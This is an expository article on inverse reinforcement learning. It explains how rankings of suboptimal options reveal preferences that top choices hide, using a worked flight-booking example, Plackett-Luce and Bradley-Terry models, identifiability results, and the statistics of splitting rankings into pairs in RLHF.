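# Inferring preferences from rankings of suboptimal options in inverse reinforcement learning

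## Rewards, choices and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. A program observes a person driving, booking flights or piloting a model helicopter, and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would explain the behaviour. Most methods assume that the person did the best thing available, or something close to it. But a person's choices may not reveal how they compare the options they didn't pick. If a traveller always takes the direct daytime flight, we learn that she likes it best, but not whether she would rather fly overnight or pay more when that flight is sold out.

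The methods already run at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers working on Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Because roads close, route planning also requires information about travellers' second and third choices.

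### Behaviour and reward

Researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of merging onto a crowded freeway. A state would record the positions and speeds of the cars, and the actions include braking and accelerating gently.

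A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a single merge from the ramp to the open lane. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "brake whenever the gap ahead is under two seconds". Some policies give probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

Features are measured properties of a state or a trajectory. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

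$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

A collision might have a weight of −100 and the middle lane a weight of +1. The discounted features along a trajectory ξ sum to φ(ξ), so the trajectory's reward is r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ). In this model, knowing what a driver wants means knowing the weights, which are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng remarked that although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

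A simpler case makes the arithmetic easier. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, imagine a shopper, Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her problem has one step, so a trajectory is just the flight she buys, and her true reward is

$$r = -\text{price} - 5 \times \text{stops} - 3 \times \text{red-eye}$$

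Suppose three flights are available: a nonstop daytime flight for 7 dollars, a red-eye with one stop for 6, and a daytime flight with one stop for 8. Their rewards are −7, −14 and −13. Alice buys the nonstop.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most under a given reward function. The learner knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and sees an expert's policy or some trajectories from it. It has to find a reward function under which no other policy does better than the expert's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for this and identified the main difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The paper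 called this degeneracy.

The extreme member of that set is the reward function that gives zero to everything. Under this or any other constant reward, every policy earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can rule these rewards out. An algorithm designed to always recognise an indifferent agent would do worse still, because such an agent may behave in any way, including exactly like one with preferences.

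One can rule out constant rewards by assumption, but plausible rewards that explain the same behavior are a bigger problem. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which the expert keeps returning to a state from which one action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value the first state itself, or may return to it only to reach one of the other two. Alice's purchase is similarly ambiguous. Even if the learner already knows her weights for price and stops, the nonstop flight is the best of the three for any red-eye weight below +4, so she could hate night flights or somewhat enjoy them.

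Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the other policies. This produces an answer only by convention, because the behaviour does not show that the expert finds the alternatives so much worse.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by having the learner match the expert's average features. If the two policies collect nearly the same average features, they earn nearly the same total under any linear reward with bounded weights. The algorithm therefore performs close to the expert's level on the true reward, though it may never recover that reward. This seems good enough for a learner that only has to do the expert's job in the expert's environment, but it is not enough when the environment changes and the learner has to choose among options the expert did not choose.

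### Choice with noise

People also do not pick the best option every time, and a method that treats each choice as perfect will read too much into a slip. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a choice c* from a choice set C, the options the person is assumed to have chosen from:

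$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0, they choose at random. In the limit of infinite β, they always choose the best option, so each choice imposes the hard constraints that the chosen option scores at least as high as every other option in C.

With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

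$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)])}$$

For a given β, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β = 1, the person chooses the higher-reward option 50 percent of the time when the difference is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 5. The weights and β enter only as a product, so someone with strong preferences who chooses inconsistently can have the same choice probabilities as someone with mild preferences who chooses more consistently. Researchers therefore commonly fix β, or the overall size of the weights, in advance. The Plackett-Luce model extends this choice model to longer rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices from the options that remain.

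Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by modelling a person who settles for good enough. They suppose that the person's average reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount, and assume nothing else about how the person chooses. The probability distribution that adds the least extra information is then the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Economists reach the same formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each option has an extra component of reward that the chooser sees and the observer does not. If those hidden components follow a type 1 extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale σ, the choice probabilities take the same form, with 1/σ in place of β. So the "noise" may be error, or it may be a good reason that nobody recorded. We cannot tell which from choices alone, because both accounts predict the same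 choices.

With enough data, the noisy model rules out the all-zero reward. Someone who cares about nothing should pick at random, so each time a person chooses the same option again, the zero reward becomes less likely. But the model does not identify a unique reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares three standard models of the expert, one perfectly optimal and two noisy, and under each, multiple rewards remain compatible with the expert's policy.

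### Updating beliefs about the weights

Since several rewards usually survive, Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability for each of them. The learner begins with a prior P(w) over possible weights, observes a choice, and applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior:

$$P(w \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid w, C)\, P(w)$$

The learner multiplies its old belief in each candidate by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

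Two candidates for Alice's reward agree on price and stops and differ only in the weight on red-eyes, which is −3 in candidate A and 0 in candidate B. The learner assigns them equal probability and sets β = 1. It then queries Alice to compare the two flights she did not buy, and she prefers the daytime one.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the 6-dollar red-eye | −14 | −11 |
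| Reward of the 8-dollar daytime flight | −13 | −13 |
| Probability of preferring the daytime flight | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Belief before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The last row is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) and its complement. If the learner instead sees Alice buy the nonstop when all three flights are on sale, belief in candidate A rises only from 50 percent to 50.4 percent, because A gives that purchase a probability of 0.997 and candidate B gives it 0.980. This contrast depends heavily on the flights chosen, since the nonstop is the best option by a wide margin under both candidates. Demonstrations can be much more informative than this. In a small grid-world that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration, a demonstration rules out more rewards than a comparison does.

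### Measuring what the learner has gained

Arora and Doshi recommend judging an inferred reward by the loss in value it causes, which is how much true reward is lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. This is the idea behind regret. They explain that comparing the two rewards weight by weight is misleading, because doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small error in one crucial place can change behaviour a great deal.

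Suppose the nonstop sells out and the learner must buy Alice one of the other two flights. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the learner's current beliefs has the smallest expected loss. Before Alice's answer, the average red-eye weight is −1.5, so the learner treats the red-eye as costing 7.5 dollars, against 8 for the daytime flight. It buys the red-eye and incurs a regret of 1 if A is true. After her answer, the average weight is about −2.6, so the learner treats the red-eye as costing 8.6 dollars and buys the daytime flight, which incurs no regret if A is true. If the learner had seen only her purchase of the nonstop, it would still have bought the red-eye.

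Regret requires knowledge of the true reward, so researchers can compute it in simulations and seldom elsewhere. Entropy needs only the learner's own beliefs. It measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

Two equally likely candidate rewards give an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14 give 0.58 bits. A learner with a bad model of the person can reach low entropy by becoming confident in the wrong reward.

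Information gain is the expected reduction in entropy from one answer, and the learner can calculate it before asking. Mindermann and colleagues use an equivalent form:

$$\text{gain} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\, H[\text{answer} \mid r]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will reply. The second, which is subtracted from it, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward, because the person's choices are noisy. If two answers are equally likely under every candidate reward, the first term is high but the gain is zero. For the question about Alice's two rejected flights, the terms are 0.98 and 0.68 bits, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. Watching her choose among all three flights has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits.

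### Kinds of observation, and two meanings of "suboptimal"

Evidence about a reward function can take several forms. In a demonstration, a person produces a trajectory to show what they want, and the choice set is every trajectory they could have produced. In a ranking, a person puts a given set of options in order, and the smallest ranking is a comparison of two options. In a written reward, a designer states the weights directly, and the learner may treat them as a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward. Jeon and colleagues fit demonstrations, comparisons and proxy rewards into the same Boltzmann formula by changing the choice set and the way each option translates into behaviour. They also warn that when the choice set isn't listed, the learner has to guess what else the person could have demonstrated, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. A comparison avoids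 that risk because both options are given.

"Suboptimal" has two meanings in this literature that are easily confused. It often describes a person who makes mistakes. Abbeel and Ng assume an expert who tries to maximise reward "without necessarily succeeding", and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators to narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) grades taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how much of the day they spent without a passenger, and learns from both weak and strong drivers.

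An option can also be called suboptimal, meaning that its true reward is lower than that of the best available option. A person can rank such options without making a mistake. Alice is right to rank the 8-dollar daytime flight above the 6-dollar red-eye, though she would buy neither while the nonstop is available.

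## What the best choice leaves unknown

Suppose that Alice's 7-dollar nonstop also flies overnight. She would still pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye, so the three flights on sale now have these rewards:

| Price | Stops | Overnight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dollars | 0 | yes | −10 |
| 8 dollars | 1 | no | −13 |
| 6 dollars | 1 | yes | −14 |

Alice buys the 7-dollar flight. Write s for the number of dollars she would pay to avoid a stop and n for the number she would pay to avoid a night in the air. A learner that knows neither, but assumes she chose perfectly, can conclude that 7 + n < 8 + s and that 7 + n < 6 + s + n. These simplify to

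$$n < 1 + s \qquad \text{and} \qquad s > 1$$

So she would pay more than a dollar to avoid a stop, and she wouldn't pay much more to avoid a night than to avoid a stop. Like her earlier purchase, this choice sets no lower limit on n, which could be zero or negative.

Now Alice also ranks the two flights she turned down, and puts the 8-dollar one above the 6-dollar one. Both have one stop, so s cancels out:

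$$8 + s < 6 + s + n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > 2$$

A learner usually has to ask Alice for this comparison, since she has no reason of her own to rank flights she won't buy. With her answer, the learner knows that 2 < n < 1 + s.

The next week Alice needs a different flight, and there are two nonstops: one overnight for 10 dollars and one by day for 11. The daytime flight is the right purchase, because taking the overnight one is as bad for her as paying 13. A learner that saw only her first purchase may assume that n is zero, buy the overnight flight and incur a regret of 2. A learner that saw the ranking will buy the daytime flight, because it is the better choice for every value of n that fits the ranking. This is guaranteed only if the price difference is no more than 2 dollars. If the daytime flight cost 2.50 more than the overnight one, Alice would still prefer it, but the learner couldn't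 rule out an n of 2.2, which would make the overnight flight the better buy.

The ranking can have this effect without removing much uncertainty overall. If s and n could each be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, with all pairs equally likely, the purchase leaves 58 percent of the pairs. Of those 58 percent, the full ranking rules out the pairs with n below 2, which leaves 40 percent. The pairs it rules out include every pair that favours the 10-dollar red-eye.

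If choices are noisy, the purchase can even make the learner slightly less confident in the true value of n. Suppose the learner knows that s is 5 and considers n = 3 and n = 0 equally likely, with β = 1. Seeing Alice buy the overnight nonstop lowers its belief in the true value, n = 3, from 50 to 49 percent, because someone who doesn't mind nights has more reason to take that flight.

### One expert, two rewards

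Castro and colleagues proved that the difference an expert's behaviour hides can be very large. Their proposition is that there exists a Markov decision process with a true reward R*, an alternative reward R̂, an expert policy and two non-expert policies π₁ and π₂, such that the expert policy is optimal under both rewards and

$$V^{\pi_1}_{R^*} \ll V^{\pi_2}_{R^*} \qquad \text{but} \qquad V^{\pi_1}_{\hat R} = V^{\pi_2}_{\hat R}$$

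V is the expected discounted reward that a policy earns. π₁ is far worse than π₂ under the true reward but just as good under the alternative.

The proof is a single example with a starting state and three actions, each leading to a different state. Many values for the true rewards work, and those below are among the simplest, where δ is any positive number.

| Action | Leads to | True reward | Alternative reward |
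|---|---|---|---|
| a (expert) | s₁ | 1 | 1 |
| b (π₁) | s₂ | −δ | 0 |
| c (π₂) | s₃ | 0 | 0 |

The expert takes action a under either reward function. The true one gives b and c rewards that differ by δ, while the alternative gives them the same reward. If δ is 1,000, b might be a crash and c a wasted afternoon, but a learner couldn't discover this even from a million demonstrations by a perfect expert, who would take a every time.

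This is only an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have hidden differences this large. The mechanism is quite general, though. When an expert never goes somewhere, their behaviour shows only that going there is no better than what they did.

Castro submitted the paper to a conference in 2011, but it was rejected, and he posted it almost unchanged in 2019 after Daniel Brown, a student working on inverse reinforcement learning in Texas, wondered how he could cite its proposition. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then restated the proposition and added a ranking. A learner that must find a reward ranking a above c and c above b can no longer treat b and c as equal. This follows almost by definition, but it matters when the environment changes. In Brown and colleagues' example, action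 a starts to lead to s₂. All three actions are then worth 0 under the alternative reward, so a learner using that reward has no reason to avoid a and loses δ if it takes a, while a learner that has the ranking takes c.

The ranking still doesn't determine δ, since a reward of −0.001 for s₂ fits it as well as −1,000 does. Suppose a new action leads to s₁ with probability 0.9 and to s₂ with probability 0.1. It beats the safe action c only if 0.9 − 0.1δ > 0, which means δ < 9, and the learner can't tell from the ranking whether that holds. The learner could quantify Alice's dislike of nights from her ranking, but only because the flights also differed in price and it knew what a dollar was worth to her.

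A limit on how badly someone performs can bound the missing size. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study a learner that watches an optimal expert and weaker ones, and knows the maximum amount ξ by which each weaker expert falls short. In their two-state example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and the weaker one takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice shows that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, and the limit shows that it is worth at most ξ more. For the three actions above, if we know that someone who takes b loses at most 5 compared with the expert, then 1 + δ is at most 5, so δ is at most 4 and the gamble is worth taking. This method requires knowing ξ, which seems harder to obtain than a ranking.

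### The grid experiment

Castro and colleagues also ran a test in a simulated room of 16 by 16 cells. Even rows were clearly better than odd rows under the true reward, but the optimal policy didn't show it. Each cell was a separate feature, so the weights an algorithm learned were its estimates of each cell's reward.

Their algorithm, RankIRL, searches for weights that separate the ranks as widely as possible. It received four ranks of policy:

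1. the optimal policy;
2. a policy that avoids odd rows and travels right along even ones;
3. a policy that avoids even rows and travels right along odd ones;
4. a policy that avoids even rows and travels left along odd ones.

For comparison, the researchers ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm with only the optimal policy as its expert. RankIRL recovered the preference for even rows, most clearly on the right-hand side of the room. The feature-matching algorithm's policy did not distinguish between rows, and its learned weights varied much more from run to run because the algorithm starts from a random policy. RankIRL's policies did at least 20 percent better when measured against the true optimum, regardless of how many trajectories they sampled.

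The recovered preference is the more convincing result, but it depends on a helpful choice of policies. The policies ranked 2 and 3 differ mainly in which rows they use, so ranking one above the other comes close to giving the algorithm the preference it is supposed to infer. RankIRL also had four kinds of behaviour to learn from, while the method it was compared with had one.

The 20 percent is harder to interpret. Both algorithms were tested in the room they had learned in, where matching the expert's features should be enough to perform nearly as well as the expert. So the shortfall probably has more to do with the instability of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in this test than with what the optimal policy leaves unknown. A test in a changed room, with the expert's usual routes blocked, would have tested the proposition more directly. Castro wrote in 2019 that he no longer had the code and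 wouldn't send the paper for review in its current form.

### When the best choice is enough

If the options never change, the learner can copy the person's choice. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that a learner facing the same task repeatedly needs only one demonstration, which it can imitate in every later round. If the 7-dollar nonstop is always on sale alongside the same two flights, it makes no difference to Alice whether the learner knows n.

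Top choices can also be enough when the person chooses from many different sets of options. If the nonstop sells out and Alice buys the 8-dollar flight, the learner gets the comparison it would otherwise have had to ask for. For someone who chooses perfectly, a ranking of ten flights carries the same information as nine purchases in a row, with each flight taken off sale after it is bought.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behaviour fits an agent that values only x, but it also fits one that gets a smaller reward at another square, y, and passes through y when this adds no steps. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to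 y, which gives the learner some idea of how the two rewards compare.

The same paper measures how much a single maze leaves unknown about the rewards. The researchers simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5 on average, which is over half the largest reward.

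An experimenter with full control over the environment can do far better. In the paper's algorithm, the experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range of possible rewards. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

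The same method would measure n, Alice's dislike of overnight flights in dollars. Suppose n could be anywhere between 0 and 10 dollars, and each time she chooses between two nonstops that differ only in price and time of day. She takes the overnight flight when it is 5 dollars cheaper, so n is below 5. She flies by day when the difference is 2.50, then overnight when it is 3.75 and again when it is about 3.13. After these four purchases, n lies between 2.50 and 3.13.

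Lower ranks still matter despite this success. In each of these experiments the agent has only two options, so its top choice shows how it ranks both, and the experimenter picks which two to compare. The researchers call such control over the environment unrealistic. A company that watches people drive, for example, can't rebuild the roads to get the comparisons it wants.

Amin and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that must take tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates the best one. The learner keeps a region of candidate weights, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts on the weights at its centre. Every correction shows that the person's policy beats the learner's proposal, which rules out half of the region, and the learner fits a smaller ellipsoid around the half that remains. With d weights between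 −1 and 1, the number of mistakes can't exceed

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

For two weights and an ε of 0.1, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes, whatever the tasks. It can therefore become reliable from top choices alone, even if it never pins down the reward. But it learns about lower-ranked options by getting them wrong, and a cap on the number of mistakes doesn't help much if one of them is a crash.

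If the person's choices are noisy, less variety in the environments may be enough. In a single environment, some changes to the reward cancel out over time and leave behaviour unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that observing someone in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ in such a way that no other change to the reward cancels out in both.

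Even when the options stay the same, noise helps the learner because people sometimes choose a suboptimal option by mistake. With β = 1, Alice would buy the 8-dollar flight about 5 times in 100 and the 6-dollar flight about 2 times in 100, and the ratio reflects her preference between the two. But the learner would need to watch a great many purchases to estimate that ratio well, and it could ask her one question instead.

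### When a ranking adds nothing

Brown and colleagues proved that a complete and correct ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than the optimal policy alone does. They measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of reward weights that fit the evidence. A full ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, so any weights that fit the ranking also fit the optimal policy. But it is easy to construct cases where the two volumes are equal, so the extra comparisons do not reduce the ambiguity.

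A learner can't infer how much someone cares about a feature from a ranking of options that don't differ on it. In a linear reward, a comparison between a and b depends only on w · (φ(a) − φ(b)), so a feature with the same value in both cancels. If both of the flights Alice rejected had been red-eyes, n would have cancelled along with s, and the learner would have found out only that she prefers to pay less.

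Rankings cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. Suppose every one-stop flight is a red-eye and every nonstop flies by day. However many flights Alice ranked, the learner would discover at most the sum s + n. It could still rank other flights of these two kinds correctly, but it could not reliably rank an overnight nonstop if an airline introduced one.

Amin and colleagues state the general condition for their setting, in which the environment is fixed and the learner can vary only the reward attached to the task. If some combination of features has the same value for every available option, no choice among those options can reveal the weight on that combination. They define a diversity score that is zero in this case and grows as the options vary more in every direction, and their upper bound on the error in the estimated weights shrinks as the score rises. The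 same algebra applies to rankings, because a ranking is a set of comparisons between the same options, so ranking ten varied flights can reveal more about the weights than ranking a thousand similar ones.

A ranking is also useless when the learner could have predicted it. If Alice prefers an 8-dollar daytime flight with one stop to a 9-dollar red-eye with one stop, her ranking shows only that n is above −1. A learner that already assumes nobody pays extra to fly at night gains nothing from it. Her ranking of the 8-dollar and 6-dollar flights was informative because she ranked the cheaper flight lower, which the learner couldn't have been sure of in advance.

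A learner can gain a lot from several demonstrators even when they perform equally well and so can't be ranked. In an experiment from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, equally good simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. The learner had no ranking, only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator fell short of the best. The error, measured as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty. The paper also proves that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out some rewards if they spend enough of their time on actions that nobody has tried before, relative to how far they may fall short.

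## Statistical models of a ranking

Deriving an inequality such as n > 2 from a ranking assumes that the ranking has no mistakes. If Alice ranks ten flights and puts two in the wrong order, there may be no reward weights that satisfy every inequality. To allow for mistakes, a learner can apply Bayes' rule as it did for single choices, but it needs a model of how people produce rankings.

### Ranking as repeated choice

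In the Plackett-Luce model, the person picks the best of all the options, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until none are left. Each pick is Boltzmann-rational. For a ranking σ of K options, with σ₁ at the top, we multiply the probabilities of the picks:

$$P(\sigma \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\sigma_i))}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp(\beta\, r(\sigma_j))}$$

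Each pick removes one option from the sum in the denominator, so this is choice without replacement. The last factor is always 1 because only one option is left.

Alice's three flights had rewards of −10 (the overnight nonstop), −13 (the daytime flight) and −14 (the cheap red-eye). With β = 0.5, the probability that she puts the nonstop first is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-6.5} + e^{-7}} = 0.736$$

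The probability that she then picks the daytime flight over the cheap one is

$$\frac{e^{-6.5}}{e^{-6.5} + e^{-7}} = 0.622$$

The whole ranking therefore has probability 0.736 × 0.622 = 0.458. Her most likely mistake is to swap the bottom two flights, whose rewards differ by only 1, and this has probability 0.278.

To learn about the weights w, we write each reward as w · φ and examine how the probability of the ranking changes with w. Suppose the learner knows how much Alice dislikes a stop but not n, her dislike of an overnight flight, measured in dollars. The true value of n is 3.

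| n | Picks the nonstop first | Then picks the daytime flight | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.622 | 0.458 |
| 6 | 0.468 | 0.881 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.982 | 0.115 |

Her top choice alone is most probable at the lowest n that the learner considers, while her ranking of the other two flights is more probable at a high n. The probability of the whole ranking is highest at about n = 4.1, though n = 3 fits almost as well, as we would expect from a single noisy ranking.

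When there are many weights, a learner can find the best fit by following the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla_w \log P(\sigma \mid w) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\phi(\sigma_i) - \bar\phi_i\right]$$

The term φ̄ᵢ is the average of the features of the options still available at pick i, weighted by the model's current choice probabilities. Each pick moves the weights towards the features of the option the person took and away from φ̄ᵢ. For a linear reward the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. But if some set of weights reproduces every ranking, doubling those weights always improves the fit, and the estimate grows without limit. A prior on the weights prevents this, as does a cap on their size. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a cap.

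The model also assumes that people rank from the top down. If Alice instead picked the worst flight first, then the worse of the remaining two, with the same β, her ranking would have a probability of 0.469 instead of 0.458. The difference is small here, but it means a learner should know how the person made the ranking.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A choice model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Plackett-Luce implies this for each pick. For any choice set C that contains a and b, the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

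$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\exp(\beta\, r(b))} = \exp(\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)])$$

When all three flights are available, Alice picks the nonstop with probability 0.736 and the daytime flight with probability 0.164. Without the cheap flight, the probabilities are 0.818 and 0.182. In both cases, she is 4.5 times as likely to pick the nonstop as the daytime flight.

Conversely, the exponential formula follows if the person builds the ranking by picking repeatedly from what remains and each pick satisfies this independence property. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) characterises the model by these two conditions. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the independence property as an axiom in 1959. The axiom is least plausible when two options are near-duplicates, because they compete mainly with each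 other.

Adding a third option also doesn't change how often one option ranks above another. Three of the six possible rankings put the daytime flight above the cheap one, and their probabilities are 0.458, 0.145 and 0.020. Before rounding, these add up to 0.622, the same probability the Bradley-Terry model gives for those two flights alone. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) gives the general result.

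We can see why by generating the ranking in a different way. If we add independent Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) noise to each option's βr and sort the options by their totals, the sorted list follows Plackett-Luce exactly. Gaussian noise would lead to a different model, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. Whether the daytime flight ranks above the cheap one depends only on those two flights' totals, so the nonstop makes no difference to their order.

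### Using part of a ranking

A learner that records only the top choice keeps just the first factor of the product. With top-k feedback, the person ranks their k favourites and leaves the rest unordered, and the learner keeps the first k factors. The unranked options stay in every denominator because each favourite beat all of them. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives algorithms that choose which sets to ask about. To meet their guarantees, these algorithms need about k times fewer questions when the person ranks their top k options than when they name only a winner.

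Longer rankings are also harder to produce because people struggle to compare many items at once. This is partly why Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short rankings, and they cite advice to ask about no more than seven items.

Some researchers keep only the best and worst options of a ranking. To do this properly under Plackett-Luce, the learner has to add up the probabilities of every ranking with those two at the ends. With nine options, there are 5,040 such rankings. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2026) describes a common shortcut in language model research: score several answers, keep the highest and lowest, and treat them as an ordinary comparison.

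The shortcut exaggerates differences in reward. Alice ranks the nonstop first and the cheap flight last with probability 0.458, and does the reverse with probability 0.018. When these two flights are at the ends of her ranking, the nonstop is therefore on top 96 percent of the time, but she would choose it only 88 percent of the time if she compared just those two. The percentages differ because the learner selects the pair after seeing the ranking, and options that are nearly tied for her on that occasion seldom end up at opposite ends. A learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to the 96 percent will estimate the difference in reward as 6.5 instead of 4.

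### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI made the best-known use of rankings in machine learning in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into comparisons between every pair of answers and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly.

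Statisticians use the term "rank breaking" for splitting a ranking into pairwise comparisons. A ranking of K options contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four options give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Rank breaking also works on partial rankings. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) breaks a single choice of a from a, b and c into "a beats b" and "a beats c". *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of pairs in a top-m ranking of K options as m(2K − m − 1)/2.

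The split likelihood multiplies the pair probabilities as if each comparison were a separate observation. For Alice's ranking, the product is 0.818 × 0.881 × 0.622 = 0.448, close to the correct 0.458. But the comparisons aren't independent. If she ranked the nonstop above the daytime flight and the daytime flight above the cheap one, she must also have ranked the nonstop above the cheap one. Three independent comparisons would form a cycle 12 percent of the time, with each flight beating one of the others, but a ranking can't contain a cycle.

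This dependence can make a learner much too confident. Suppose β = 1 and a labeller ranks nine answers, with answer X first. The learner knows that the other eight are equally good, and thinks it equally likely that X is just as good or that its reward is 1 higher. Under Plackett-Luce, X comes first with a probability of 0.11 if it is no better and 0.25 if it is, so the belief that X is better should rise from 50 to 70 percent. A learner that splits the ranking into pairs treats X's eight wins as independent, each with a probability of 0.50 or 0.73, and its belief rises to 95 percent, even though a single generous judgement of X would have produced all eight wins.

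The problem grows with the length of the ranking. When all K options are equally good, the true variance of the split estimate is (K + 1)/3 times what the learner would calculate assuming independence. For nine options, the learner's error bars should be 1.8 times as wide. This matters most to a learner that keeps a posterior or uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask next. InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a single score, so it did not rely on error bars this way.

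Splitting affects the estimates themselves much less. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a linear reward and rankings that follow Plackett-Luce, splitting and the full likelihood both converge on the true weights, although the full likelihood has a smaller variance when there is a lot of data. Their guarantee for limited data is weaker for the full likelihood, but they think this is because their proof is loose. With nine equally good options, a learner that splits needs about 14 percent more rankings for the same accuracy. Han and Xu compare the same two methods and describe a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

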